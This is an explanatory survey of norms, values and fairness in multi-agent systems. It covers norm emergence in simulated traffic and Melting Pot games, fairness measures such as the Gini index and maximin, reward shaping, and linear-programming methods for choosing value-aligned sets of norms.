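# Values, Ethics and Fairness in the Emergence of Norms among Artificial Agents

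## Norms, values and fairness among artificial agents

A normative multi-agent system is a group of software agents that share an environment in which norms regulate what they do. The agents can follow, break, enforce or change the norms. For example, two cars may reach a junction without traffic lights at the same moment from different directions. If both go, they crash, and if both stop, they lose time. After enough such meetings, the cars may settle into a norm under which east-west traffic always yields to north-south traffic. This norm prevents crashes, but when north-south traffic is heavy, an east-west driver may wait for a very long time. Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, observed simulated cars arrive at a norm of this kind. Researchers who study values, guilt and ethical principles in multi-agent systems investigate whether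 agents can reach norms that keep order without disadvantaging a few of them.

### What a norm consists of

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, decides and acts. It often acts for a person or an organisation, called its principal in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020). Several agents whose actions affect one another make up a multi-agent system. A norm is a standard of behaviour that this society of agents expects of its members.

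Researchers break each norm into parts so that a program can reason about it. Many use a form that comes from Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*. A norm has a subject, on whom it falls, and an object, the party with respect to whom it arises. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is what the subject must, may or must not bring about. Singh also includes a fifth part, the organisation within which the norm holds, which later authors often drop. If a researcher borrows an ocean sensor and promises to return it within an hour of a request, the borrower is the subject, the owner is the object, the request is the antecedent and the return is the consequent.

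That promise is a commitment. The borrower breaks it if the owner asks for the sensor and does not get it back, that is, if the antecedent is true and the consequent false. The subject of a prohibition breaks it when both are true. *Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021) gives the example of a grocery manager, Caleb, who prohibits a customer, Bob, from jumping the queue, and writes it as P(Bob, Caleb, lining up at the store, jump). Singh also includes authorizations, which permit an action under a condition, and powers, which let an agent change the norms themselves. An agent can have a power without permission to use it. For example, a system administrator may have the power to create accounts but be prohibited from creating them without approval. An account created in violation of the prohibition still works until somebody revokes it.

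Singh's list has no separate entry for obligation, the central notion of deontic logic, the formal study of duties and permissions. A commitment serves most of the same purpose and also specifies the party to whom the subject owes the duty. Authors who treat obligations separately tend to define them in terms of time. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), an obligation consists of a condition that triggers it, a condition that discharges it, and the period within which the agent must get from the first to the second. A prohibition in the same scheme forbids certain effects, such as emptying an apple orchard, at all times. The distinction is a matter of convenience, because negating the effect turns an obligation into a prohibition and vice versa.

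Norms also have exceptions. The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) defines an obligation as defeated, and so no longer in force, when another norm permits the opposite under some condition and the agent can infer that the condition holds. For example, a permission for ambulances on call might defeat a rule that cars must stop at a line, so an ambulance on call could drive on without violating the rule.

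### Conventions and sanctions

A convention is a regularity that solves a coordination problem, such as driving on one side of the road. Each driver wants to drive on the same side as the others, so the practice needs no policing. Cordova, Taverner and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems*, describe a scale that runs from conventions through social norms to laws. Social norms are enforced by disapproval or exclusion, and laws by formal penalties. A practice can move along the scale. Their example is bowing in Japan, which began as a courtly gesture and now gives offence if omitted.

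The junction norm resembles a convention, since traffic from either direction could be the one to yield and any settled rule is better than none. But unlike the choice between driving on the left and on the right, it benefits some drivers at the expense of others, which raises a question of fairness. Drivers who always have to yield have a reason to defect, so norms of this sort often need sanctions to sustain them.

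A sanction is a positive or negative reaction to behaviour, such as Alice's scowl when Bob jumps the queue or the poor rating an owner gives a borrower who tampers with an instrument. A self-directed sanction affects only the agent that issues it. The usual example is guilt, which in a program is a number that lowers the agent's own reward or utility. Mashayekhi and colleagues say they use the word "guilt" as a metaphor and do not claim psychological realism.

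Instead of relying on sanctions, designers can remove the forbidden action from the agent's options, which researchers call regimentation. Singh uses it inside a system, where access controls can block an unauthorised request, and keeps prohibitions and sanctions for actions the system cannot control, such as a member posting shared data on another website. *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2019) reports an argument by Bench-Capon and Modgil that fully regimented agents do not operate through norms at all, because they cannot disobey.

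### Where norms come from

An authority or designer can set a society's norms from above, as legislators do with traffic law, or norms can emerge from below as agents interact, as when bus passengers come to give up their seats to the elderly. Norms set from above are explicit and can take effect at once, but if a programmer fixed them at design time, someone has to redesign every agent when circumstances change. Emergent norms can adapt without a redesign and do not need a central authority whose failure would bring the system down, but nobody has vetted them.

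Morris-Martin and colleagues describe five stages in the development of a norm among agents that keep an explicit record of the norms they know. At creation, someone introduces the behaviour. For example, a car yields to north-south traffic, or a programmer adds a car that does. At identification, other agents learn that yielding is expected, either by watching or by receiving a message. At adoption, each agent compares the new norm with its goals and existing norms, then decides whether to accept or ignore it. Adopters may then pass the norm to others, which is propagation. The last stage, emergence, comes when a set share of the population follows the norm. Other authors divide the process differently. A widely used version by Savarimuthu and Cranefield includes enforcement as a stage, and Cordova and colleagues include internalisation, forgetting and transformation after adoption.

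Most simulations use simpler agents and a shorter cycle of creation, propagation and emergence. An agent in such a model copies a neighbour, or learns by trial and error which action is rewarded, and has no concept of a norm. Morris-Martin and colleagues doubt whether a norm can properly be said to have emerged in these models, since the agents have found only the most popular or most rewarded action, and only the observer calls it a norm. Their doubt is fair, and it also explains why "norm" in this literature sometimes means what agents ought to do and sometimes only what most of them do.

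A norm is usually said to have emerged once 90% of agents follow it. This threshold is a working choice. Published models have used thresholds from 35% to 100%, and few authors specify how long the agreement must last. The threshold measures only how many agents follow a practice, so a practice can pass it while harming the agents who follow it. Morris-Martin and colleagues mention a human example, the extortion rackets that are normal in places under Mafia control.

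### How values differ from norms

One way to judge a norm is by the values it serves. Theories of value in this literature come mostly from social psychology. Shalom Schwartz, whose theory is the most widely used, treats values as broad motivational goals such as security, achievement and benevolence. Milton Rokeach had earlier separated terminal values, the end states people want, such as freedom or happiness, from instrumental values, the modes of behaviour that lead to those end states. Values are also tied to emotion. In an example from the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), people who value independence become aroused when something threatens it and despair when they cannot protect it.

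Psychology distinguishes values from norms by their scope. Values transcend specific actions and situations, while norms usually refer to particular ones (Schwartz, 2022). For example, honesty can matter in work, sport, politics and friendship, but the rule against jumping the queue applies only in queues. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) adds that values motivate an agent from within, whereas norms are expectations that come from outside.

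For a programmer the most useful contrast is the one that Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, draw. A norm is a condition that conduct meets or fails to meet. A value is an objective that conduct promotes or demotes by degrees. A car either stopped at the line or did not, but it can drive more or less safely. Put together, the two give an agent a problem of constrained choice. In a situation $s$ it picks

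$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a} \; v(s,a) \quad \text{subject to } (s,a) \in AR,$$

where $v(s,a)$ measures how far action $a$ promotes the value and $AR$, the acceptable region, contains every pairing of situation and action that the norms allow. The formula also shows where things can go wrong. If the norms are badly drawn, the best action for the value may lie outside the acceptable region, and an agent that obeys will never take it. Sileno and Zurek therefore treat the assessment of the norms as a separate task that someone has to keep up.

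People mostly recognise the same values but rank them differently. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) draws on findings from 82 countries, in which individuals differed substantially in their priorities even though the average ranking was similar across most societies. A value preference is a ranking of this kind, and it can depend on context. Murukannaiah and colleagues describe Charlie, who is visually impaired and prefers safety to privacy when travelling, so his agent photographs the surroundings and sends the pictures to friends. When a trusted friend, Dave, travels with him, the agent should stop because it no longer needs to give up privacy. The preference $(\text{safety} \succ \text{privacy}, \text{travelling})$ holds, but $(\text{safety} \succ \text{privacy}, \text{travelling with Dave})$ need not. An agent that had learned a single ranking for Charlie would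 therefore act wrongly on one of the two trips.

Norms can diverge from values. A vaccination mandate may conflict with a person's values, or it may stay in force after the pandemic that justified it has ended. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues point out that compliance rates do not reveal such a mismatch, since people who believe in a norm and people who fear the penalty behave alike.

### Three yardsticks for fairness

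The driver who goes first at the junction and the driver who waits both obey the norm. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Elessar*, conclude from such cases that "norm compliance is a weak standard for ethicality", because an action can be legitimate and still be unjust. A stronger standard has to take into account how the agents fare, which researchers mostly assess with three measures.

Social welfare is the total or the average benefit across the society. It belongs to the utilitarian criterion, which ranks societies by their aggregate and disregards how the benefit is spread. Minimum experience is the outcome of the worst-off agent. The maximin principle, which the philosopher John Rawls defended and which some researchers have since built into learning agents, makes that minimum as high as possible. The Gini index measures inequality, and so it suits the egalitarian criterion as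 Murukannaiah and colleagues define it, which is to keep disparities small. For $n$ agents with outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and mean $\bar{x}$,

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

The index is 0 when all have the same and approaches 1 when one agent in a large society has everything.

Suppose two societies of four agents have outcomes (10, 10, 10, 10) and (25, 10, 6, 3). The first has a total of 40, a minimum of 10 and a Gini index of 0. The second has a total of 44 and a minimum of 3. To find its Gini index, the gaps between its six pairs of agents are 15, 19, 22, 4, 7 and 3, which add up to 70. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it is 140. The denominator is $2 \times 16 \times 11 = 352$, which gives an index of about 0.40. A utilitarian prefers the second society because its total is higher, but the first is better by both the minimum and the Gini index.

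A third society, (20, 12, 12, 11), separates those two as well.

| Outcomes | Total | Minimum | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 25, 10, 6, 3 | 44 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 20, 12, 12, 11 | 55 | 11 | 0.12 |

Maximin ranks the third society above the first because its worst-off member has 11, while the Gini index ranks the first higher. Authors in this field sometimes use "egalitarian" for both ideas, so one should check which they mean. The Gini index also doesn't measure how well off the agents are, so four agents with 1 each get the same perfect score as four with 10 each. With only four agents it cannot exceed 0.75, which makes figures from small and large simulations hard to compare.

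All three measures depend on the choice of what to count and over what period. The junction norm looks harsh on east-west drivers if only the delay at one crossing is counted. But if the same people drive north-south on the way home, much of the unfairness disappears over a day.

### Learning from reward

Many of the agents in this research acquire their behaviour through reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$ and finds itself in a new state $s'$. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward it can expect in the long run from taking $a$ in $s$, and after each step it corrects the estimate:

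$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The bracketed term is the difference between what the agent has just found and what it expected. Suppose a car starts with an estimate of 0 for going, crashes, and receives −10 with no later rewards. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the estimate falls to −2, and after a second crash to −3.6. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tries one at random, because otherwise it might never discover that stopping is better. Mashayekhi and colleagues use a simpler rule that leaves out the term for later rewards. When there are too many states to list, a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

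Nothing in the update refers to other agents. If a car earns 4 for going and 0 for stopping, it learns to go, however long the other driver has waited. Reward shaping is the usual way to alter this. The designer adds a term $F$ to the reward from the environment, so that the agent learns from

$$r' = r + F.$$

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024), for instance, makes $F$ a self-directed sanction that is positive when the worst-off agent's position improves and negative when it gets worse. At the junction, a term of −5 for driving past someone who has waited too long lowers the car's reward for going from 4 to −1, so it learns to let the other through. With a term of −3, the reward would still be 1 and the car would keep going. Engineers often use shaping just to speed up learning and take care not to change the best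 course of action. Here the purpose is to change it, so the designer makes an ethical choice in setting the size of $F$.

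## Early models of norm emergence and of learning norms by observation

In the first models of emergent conventions, agents learned only from their own rewards, with no added term for what a designer thought they should care about. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the Emergence of Social Conventions*, gave each agent a rule called highest cumulative reward. The agent records how much reward each action has brought it over its recent encounters, and switches only if another action has brought more than its current one. It does not need to know its partners' rewards.

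### Conventions from reward alone

In a game where two cars meet on a narrow road, each keeps to its left or its right. If both make the same choice, they pass and earn 1 each. Otherwise they collide and lose 1 each. Suppose cars A and B start by keeping left, C and D start by keeping right, and every car remembers all its encounters.

| Meeting | Reward to each | What the cars do next |
|---|---|---|
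| A (left) and B (left) | +1 | Both stay on the left |
| A (left) and C (right) | −1 | A's total for the left is 0, no worse than for the right, so it stays. C has −1 for the right and 0 for the left, so it switches |
| B (left) and D (right) | −1 | B stays and D switches, for the same reasons |

After three meetings all four cars keep left. If only the first meeting changes, so that C meets D instead of A meeting B, C and D each gain 1 on the right, which is enough to keep them there after a collision. When A then meets C and B meets D, A and B have no earlier gain to offset their loss, so they switch, and all four cars end up on the right. The two sides are equally good, and the order of the meetings determines which one the cars adopt.

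In a large population, let $p$ be the share of cars that keep left. A car that meets partners at random can expect

$$E[\text{left}] = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1, \qquad E[\text{right}] = 1 - 2p.$$

Keeping left has the higher average payoff whenever $p$ is above one half. If 60% of cars keep left, their average payoff is 0.2 per meeting, compared with −0.2 for cars that keep right, so more cars switch to the left and the gap widens. An even split is unstable because any chance departure from it grows.

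Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that in a certain class of games their rule guarantees eventual convergence on a "rationally acceptable" convention. In a student paper on their work, Swerdfeger describes this standard as a payoff no lower than the game's maxmin value, which is the most an agent can secure whatever its partner does. Unlike Rawls's similarly named maximin principle, the standard compares each agent with its own fallback position and ignores how the worst-off agent fares relative to the rest. It is also a low standard, because a car that commits itself to one side of the road can be sure of getting only −1.

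Researchers usually say a norm has emerged when 90% of agents follow it, a threshold that *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) traces to James Kittock's 1993 simulations. Kittock also varied which agents could interact. When agents on a ring could interact with others further away, fewer steps separated any two of them, and the population converged faster.

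In 2007, Sandip Sen and Stéphane Airiau treated the problem as one of reinforcement learning, which they called social learning. At each step, every agent meets a randomly selected member of the population, and its payoff depends only on that encounter. Since an agent rarely has a history with any particular partner, it in effect learns how the population as a whole behaves. Sen and Airiau's examples were choosing which side of the road to drive on and deciding who yields at a junction. Morris-Martin and colleagues report that when several combinations of actions had equal payoffs, each emerged as the norm equally often. At a junction, this means that chance determines which drivers wait. Morris-Martin and colleagues also report that convergence took longer when agents had more actions to choose from.

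A population can also fail to converge on a single norm. In work by Hu and Leung that Morris-Martin and colleagues describe, small communities settled on different actions with equal payoffs, and no global norm emerged. To break up such local conventions, other researchers have let agents drop some of their links and form new ones.

A population can also settle on the worse of two conventions. Suppose that in the road game two cars on the left each get a reward of 2, perhaps because the surface is better there, while two on the right still get 1 and cars that collide still get -1. The expected reward is now $3p - 1$ on the left and $1 - 2p$ on the right, so left is better only if $p$ is above 0.4. If 70% of cars happen to start on the right, each learner does best by staying there, and the population tends towards the right even though everyone would get twice the reward on the left. Abeywickrama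 and colleagues point out that most earlier models could not represent this case, because they treated pairs of actions as either compatible and optimal or incompatible. Their own model, of a driverless car turning left at a T-junction, adds combinations that are compatible but not optimal.

### Punishment and unpopular norms

When agents could gain by breaking a norm, modellers usually add punishment by peers, who lose something by punishing. Morris-Martin and colleagues compare a design by Savarimuthu and colleagues, in which each punisher decides whether reacting to a violation is worth that loss, with one by Boella and van der Torre, in which certain "defender" agents are obliged to monitor and sanction. Violators do not change their behaviour if there are too few enforcers, but if there are too many, the losses from enforcement may exceed what the norm is worth.

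Some models add a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who fail to punish a violation. This removes the temptation to leave punishment to others, but early versions assumed that every agent could see every violation and every punishment. Cordova and colleagues describe a later model in which agents can punish only what they observe directly.

The same machinery can sustain a norm that hardly anyone wants. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, modelled 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. In the main experiment five agents are true believers, who always comply and who press others to comply when they see deviance. The other 995 privately oppose the norm, with convictions $S_i$ that vary evenly between 0 and 0.38. Let $E_j$ be 1 if neighbour $j$ enforces the norm, −1 if it enforces deviance and 0 if it does neither. An opponent with $N$ neighbours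 complies when

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} E_j > S_i,$$

and it also enforces the norm when the same pressure exceeds $S_i + K$, where $K = 0.125$ is the cost of enforcement. The second rule rests on the idea that people who conform for approval fear exposure as impostors, so they prove their sincerity by putting pressure on others.

If three true believers stand next to one another, an opponent who borders all three faces a pressure of 3/8, or 0.375, as long as nobody presses the other way. Almost any opponent would comply at that level, and the roughly two thirds with convictions below 0.25 would also start to enforce the norm. Their neighbours then have three or more enforcers around them, and the process repeats across the grid. The true believers stop enforcing once everyone nearby complies, but opponents of the norm continue to enforce it. In one run that Centola and colleagues plot, everyone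 except the true believers was enforcing the norm by step 80.

Whether a cascade occurs depends on which agents can observe each other. It failed when the five believers were scattered at random, and also when every agent could observe every other, because five enforcers in a thousand exert a pressure of only about 0.005. There, believers had to make up about a third of the population before they could force the norm on the rest. Random links between distant agents weakened cascades once they replaced more than about 1% of local ties, and above 10% no cascade occurred. Such links speed up the spread of an ordinary convention, but here they reduce the overlap between neighbourhoods, so an opponent is less likely to have several enforcers around it at once. Adding as many fanatical opponents as there were believers did not stop the spread.

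When Centola and colleagues let false enforcers gradually come to believe in the norm, the norm collapsed. The converts no longer had anything to hide, so they stopped pressuring others to comply, and eventually two thirds of the population refused.

The model shows that a norm can satisfy Kittock's 90% criterion even when more than 99% of the population would rather be rid of it. Convergence is therefore evidence only that a practice is stable under the rewards and pressures of a given society. The model does not establish how often such unpopular norms arise among people. Centola and colleagues call it one of several possible accounts of social pressure, and they know of no empirical study that clearly favours any of them.

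### Learning the norms of an existing society

An agent that joins a society with established norms has to learn them, often without a list. Cranefield, Meneguzzi, Oren and Savarimuthu proposed a Bayesian method for this in 2016. Earlier methods learned from either compliance or violation, while theirs uses both. The agent starts with a probability that a given norm exists and revises it by comparing how likely each observation would be with and without the norm.

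Suppose an agent enters a shop and believes there is a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25, that the shop has a norm against queue-jumping. It assumes that hurried customers jump the queue 50% of the time without the norm and 10% of the time with it. Each hurried customer who waits multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After five have waited, the odds are about 4.7 and the probability is 83%. If a sixth jumps the queue, the odds fall by a factor of five and the probability drops to 49%. If the others then scowl, and scowling is twelve times likelier where the norm exists, the probability rises to 92%. In this example, a violation that draws a sanction is stronger evidence for the norm than a single case of compliance, because the jump and the scowl together multiply the odds by 2.4, compared with 1.8 for one customer who waits.

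Sanctions are the only source of normative information for the agents of Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Their agents cannot see one another's rewards, but every act of punishment is public, as if drivers recorded each honk of a horn in a shared database. Each agent trains a classifier, a neural network that looks at the scene before a possible punishment and estimates the probability $\Psi$ that the group would punish. The agent then receives an internal reward for punishing in line with that estimate:

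$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi \ge 0.5,\\ -\beta & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi < 0.5,\\ 0 & \text{if it does not punish.}\end{cases}$$

In the main experiments $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$, so agents lost more by punishing against the group's view than they gained by punishing in line with it. No norm exists at the start. The classifiers learn a chance pattern in early punishments and lead agents to repeat it, and other agents learn to avoid whatever gets punished.

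Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in two games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments from DeepMind. In the first, sixteen agents eat and replant red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so the agents do best if they agree on one colour. But planting takes time away from eating, and half the agents get double reward from red berries while the other half get it from green. In the second game, agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, because apples stop growing if they clean both equally. In both games an agent can "zap" another at short range. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts takes 10 points from the target and removes it for another 25 steps.

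Over 20 runs of the berry game, the most common colour came to occupy more than half the field on average. The agents earned more total reward than ordinary learners, even after losses from punishment. They also coordinated better and earned more reward in ten runs of the cleaning game. The amount of zapping stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from a change in how the agents used zapping.

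Further tests in the cleaning game showed how much the result depends on the set-up. If the classifiers kept learning throughout training, reward rose early and then fell, so the researchers had to freeze them partway. They suspect that a classifier forgets how to judge behaviour that has died out. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with public sanctions. The environments also made the classifiers' task much easier, because each agent took on the colour of what it had last planted or cleaned and turned grey after eating. A single image was therefore enough to identify a likely free-rider, which is seldom possible with people.

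Some groups settled on blue berries. If all agents eat equally many berries, a blue field gives each agent a reward of 1 per berry, while a red field gives half of them 2 and the other half 1. Blue is therefore worse for half the agents and better for none, yet the agents punished anyone who departed from it. A red field is unequal, however, and total reward does not measure inequality. Vinitsky and colleagues say that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. They regard this as an advantage for modelling human societies, though it would be a fault in a system people had to live with.

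Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan set sanctions aside in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Their agents assume that everyone else follows a common set of explicit rules while pursuing private ends. If an agent that likes apples walks past some on another's land, a rule against taking them would explain it. The learner holds a probability for each of 68 candidate norms and updates each one separately:

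$$P_{t+1}(\nu) \propto \pi(a \mid h, s, \nu)\, P_t(\nu).$$

Here $\nu$ is a norm, $h$ is the history so far, $s$ is the present state and $a$ is what the others have just done. To find $\pi$, the learner uses planning to calculate how likely the others would be to act that way if $\nu$ were in force. Once it is confident enough that a norm is in force, it complies, because its designers gave it an internal penalty for violations.

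The environment combines several Melting Pot games. Agents gather apples, which regrow faster where other apples are left standing and more slowly as a river becomes polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including one that forbade picking apples where few remained, one that required cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted, and one that required farmers to pay their cleaners in apples. A fourth agent, a Bayesian learner, watched them for 300 steps and learned 83% of the norms in force. Comparable learning from reward and punishment takes millions of steps. The Bayesian learner has an advantage in this comparison, however, because it can observe every action, has a working model of the environment, and starts from a list of possible norms that includes the correct ones.

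The learner also believed in many norms that did not exist. With all five norms in force, only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, and with a single norm in force the figure was 6%. One cause was that it mistook regularities for rules. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved while it was more than 55% polluted, and the learner inferred that moving in such conditions was forbidden. It also underestimated a real norm, the duty to pay cleaners. Farmers had to chase cleaners to hand over the apples and often failed, so the learner's confidence in that duty averaged only 0.4. Such an agent could follow pointless restrictions while neglecting a duty to pay others for their work.

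The five norms raised total reward and kept the apple fields from drying out, and the cleaning duties helped more than the limits on picking. But Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had chosen those norms to be useful. In a further experiment, three learners with no experienced agents to copy converged on shared norms, many of which served no function. The researchers attribute this to the internal cost of violation, which makes agents follow a rule because they believe it exists, whether or not it benefits them. Philosophers would object that an agent that learns this way finds out what its society does, which doesn't establish how it ought to act.

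Norms can also disappear between generations. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced old agents with newcomers, the limit on picking apples survived even with lifespans of 50 steps, because everyone followed it and a newcomer had five agents to observe. But duties tied to a role disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. A young cleaner could learn only from the one other cleaner, and agents that were still unsure of a duty often stopped partway through performing it, so others had less to observe.

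### Values in the literature, and work since

Few such models had values built into them by 2024, judging by the systematic review by Cordova and colleagues. They searched five databases for work published since 2005, added two papers by hand, and reduced 304 records to 39. In about thirty of the 39, norms spread as agents learn from interaction. The review's table of factors lists only four under values and two under emotions. One of the four is the junction model of Mashayekhi and colleagues. In another, agents with different degrees of concern for others decide whether to wear masks in a pandemic.

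The count is approximate. The reviewers dropped 29 papers with fewer than one citation a year, exempting those from 2023 and 2024, and they discuss value-based work that is not among the 39. They also sometimes infer that values play a part in a model that does not represent them explicitly. Even so, four papers out of 39 are little evidence for the review's conclusion that shared values are important in the adoption and maintenance of norms. That conclusion also treats values mainly as something that helps norms take hold, rather than as a way to judge whether they should. The reviewers suggest that future research could integrate emotional and ethical dynamics more explicitly.

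Recent work in this line has given agents more say over the norms themselves. In *Emergence of Secondary Norm from Distributed Interaction of Autonomous Agents* (Zappia, Muzaffarov and colleagues, 2026), agents move about a shared space under a primary norm against collisions. A secondary norm fines those who break it, and the agents vote on the size of the fine according to how frustrated they are. Without central control, the votes settled on a stable, meaningful fine under several voting methods, and the system reached the intended balance between safety and efficiency. The fine worked only if it made agents less likely to collide in future. Letting agents set the penalty is a real step beyond Vinitsky and colleagues' games, where the designers fixed it in advance. But a fine that relieves most agents' frustration may still fall hardest on a few.

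## Choosing norms by the values they support, from 2013

Agents that vote on a fine decide one detail of a norm that somebody else wrote. A designer or a public authority can instead choose whole norms before they take effect, based on the values each would support. Every norm is then scrutinised, unlike norms that emerge, but whoever chooses the norms has to know what the society values and predict what the norms will do.

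*No Smoking Here* (2013), an early paper by Francien Dechesne and colleagues, uses two agent-based simulations to model how a society's culture, described by its members' values, affects whether people accept a norm and comply with it. Its case is the introduction of anti-smoking laws. On this account, a ban that works in one country may fail in another where people rank values differently. Dechesne and colleagues took the law as given, whereas later researchers tried to compute which norms a society should adopt based on its values.

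### Selecting a consistent set of norms

City governments that invite proposals from citizens can receive far more than they can adopt. Madrid's participation portal held over two thousand when *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to choose among them. The authority lists the candidate norms and records how they relate. Two norms are exclusive if they cannot both hold, and substitutable if either can replace the other. One norm generalises another if it covers everything the other does. A set of norms is sound if it contains no exclusive pairs and no redundant norms.

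Their example is border control at an airport.

| Norm | Content | Value it supports |
|---|---|---|
| $n_1$ | All passengers may cross the border | Free movement |
| $n_2$ | All passengers must register their passports | Safety |
| $n_3$ | All passengers must fill in a form | Safety |
| $n_4$ | Local passengers must fill in a form | Safety |
| $n_5$ | Visitors must fill in a form | Safety |

A border cannot let everyone simply cross and also make them register or fill in a form, so $n_1$ excludes $n_2$ and $n_3$. Registration and the form both reveal who is crossing, so $n_2$ and $n_3$ are substitutable. The general form $n_3$ covers $n_4$ and $n_5$, so it cannot appear with either of them. $n_4$ and $n_5$ cannot appear together either, because combined they amount to $n_3$.

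The society then ranks its values from $v_1$, the most preferred, to $v_m$. Each value receives a number that is one more than the sum of the numbers of all the values below it:

$$u(v_i) = 1 + \sum_{k=i+1}^{m} u(v_k).$$

From the bottom of the ranking upwards this gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so each value outweighs all the lower ones together. If the society prefers free movement to safety, free movement counts 2 and safety 1. A norm scores the sum of the values it supports, and a set scores the sum of its norms. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the authority adopts norm $n_i$ and 0 if it does not. The task is then to find

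$$\max\; 2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5,$$

with a constraint such as $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ for each pair that cannot appear together. This is a linear program, a problem in which the goal and the constraints are all weighted sums, and standard software can solve it. Two sets tie for the best score of 3: free crossing with a form for locals, and free crossing with a form for visitors. Passport registration with either of these forms scores 2, and the general form alone scores 1.

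The winning sets are odd because they let everyone cross without doing anything further, yet require one group of passengers to fill in a form. The solver can select these sets because Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues marked free crossing as incompatible with the form for everyone but not with the forms for locals or visitors. If those two exclusions are added, free crossing can only be selected by itself, and it then scores 2 and ties with passport registration plus a form. The solver's answer is therefore the best set only relative to relations that someone has specified by hand.

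The authority can also consider what the norms cost and how many of the proposals a set represents. In one variant of the example, which leaves values out, the budget is 5 and free crossing costs nothing, so the solver picks free crossing alone. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues then raised its cost to 6 to reflect a political judgement, that neighbouring countries might object to unchecked passports, and the solver picked passport registration instead.

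A year later, in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) let norms demote values as well as promote them, on a scale from −1 to 1. In their version of the border example, free crossing fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety, while the other norms do the reverse. They report the same two winning sets as before, but their formula does not produce them. Suppose safety is worth $b$ and free movement $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive. Free crossing scores $(a + b) - b = a$, and each form scores $b - (a + b) = -a$. Free crossing with a form therefore scores 0, which is less than free crossing alone.

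Their experiments measured computing time, which can grow very fast with the number of norms. In the hardest settings, before values were added, a commercial solver needed about 1.6 seconds for 500 norms and 280 seconds for 5,000. Linking norms to values at random raised the median time for 5,000 norms only from 199 to 227 seconds. The method is therefore fast enough for real consultations, such as a French website for citizen lawmaking that had collected 1,411 proposed articles by November 2017. But the researchers generated the norms in these tests at random, so the results don't show that people would be better off under the chosen norms.

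### From numbers to a ranking

The doubling numbers protect a highly ranked value against any single norm that supports lower ones, but not against several such norms together. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) shows this with a larger version of the border example. The authority can now ask travellers to show an identity card or a passport, to pass a security check and to fill in a customs form, which may apply to everyone, to foreigners or to locals. Free crossing excludes all six of these norms. By the older method, the passport, the security check and the general form score 1 each, or 3 together, while free crossing scores 2, so the safety norms win even though the society ranks free movement higher.

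Serramia and colleagues also objected to asking decision makers for exact degrees of support. Such degrees are hard to establish, and turning qualitative judgements into numbers invites error and bias. The 2020 method needs only the ranking of values and a list of the norms that promote each value. It works in two stages:

1. It turns the ranking of values into a ranking of norms, with a rule called lex-cel from social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences. Free crossing comes top because it supports the top value, and the six safety norms tie below it.
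2. It compares sets of norms in the way a dictionary orders words. It counts how many norms each set has from the top class, and looks at the next class only if those counts are equal. Free crossing alone has the counts (1, 0), and the three safety norms have (0, 3), so free crossing wins.

The final calculation is still a linear program, with a weight of 7 for free crossing and 1 for each safety norm. The six safety norms have a total weight of only 6, so no combination of them can outweigh the top value. Serramia and colleagues proved that the program and the ranking always give equivalent answers.

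The remedy is drastic because a ranking does not show how strong a preference is. A thousand safety norms could not outweigh one norm for free movement, even if the society preferred free movement only slightly. The old bias also returns when the society values safety and free movement equally. All seven norms then fall into one class, the method picks the set with the most norms, and three safety norms again beat free crossing. The result therefore depends on how finely the drafters happened to divide the safety rules.

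The 2020 method also leaves out demotion, and it does not allow two mutually exclusive norms to promote the same value. The second restriction would rule out ordinary cases such as speed limits of 30 and 50 kilometres an hour, which exclude each other but both promote safety.

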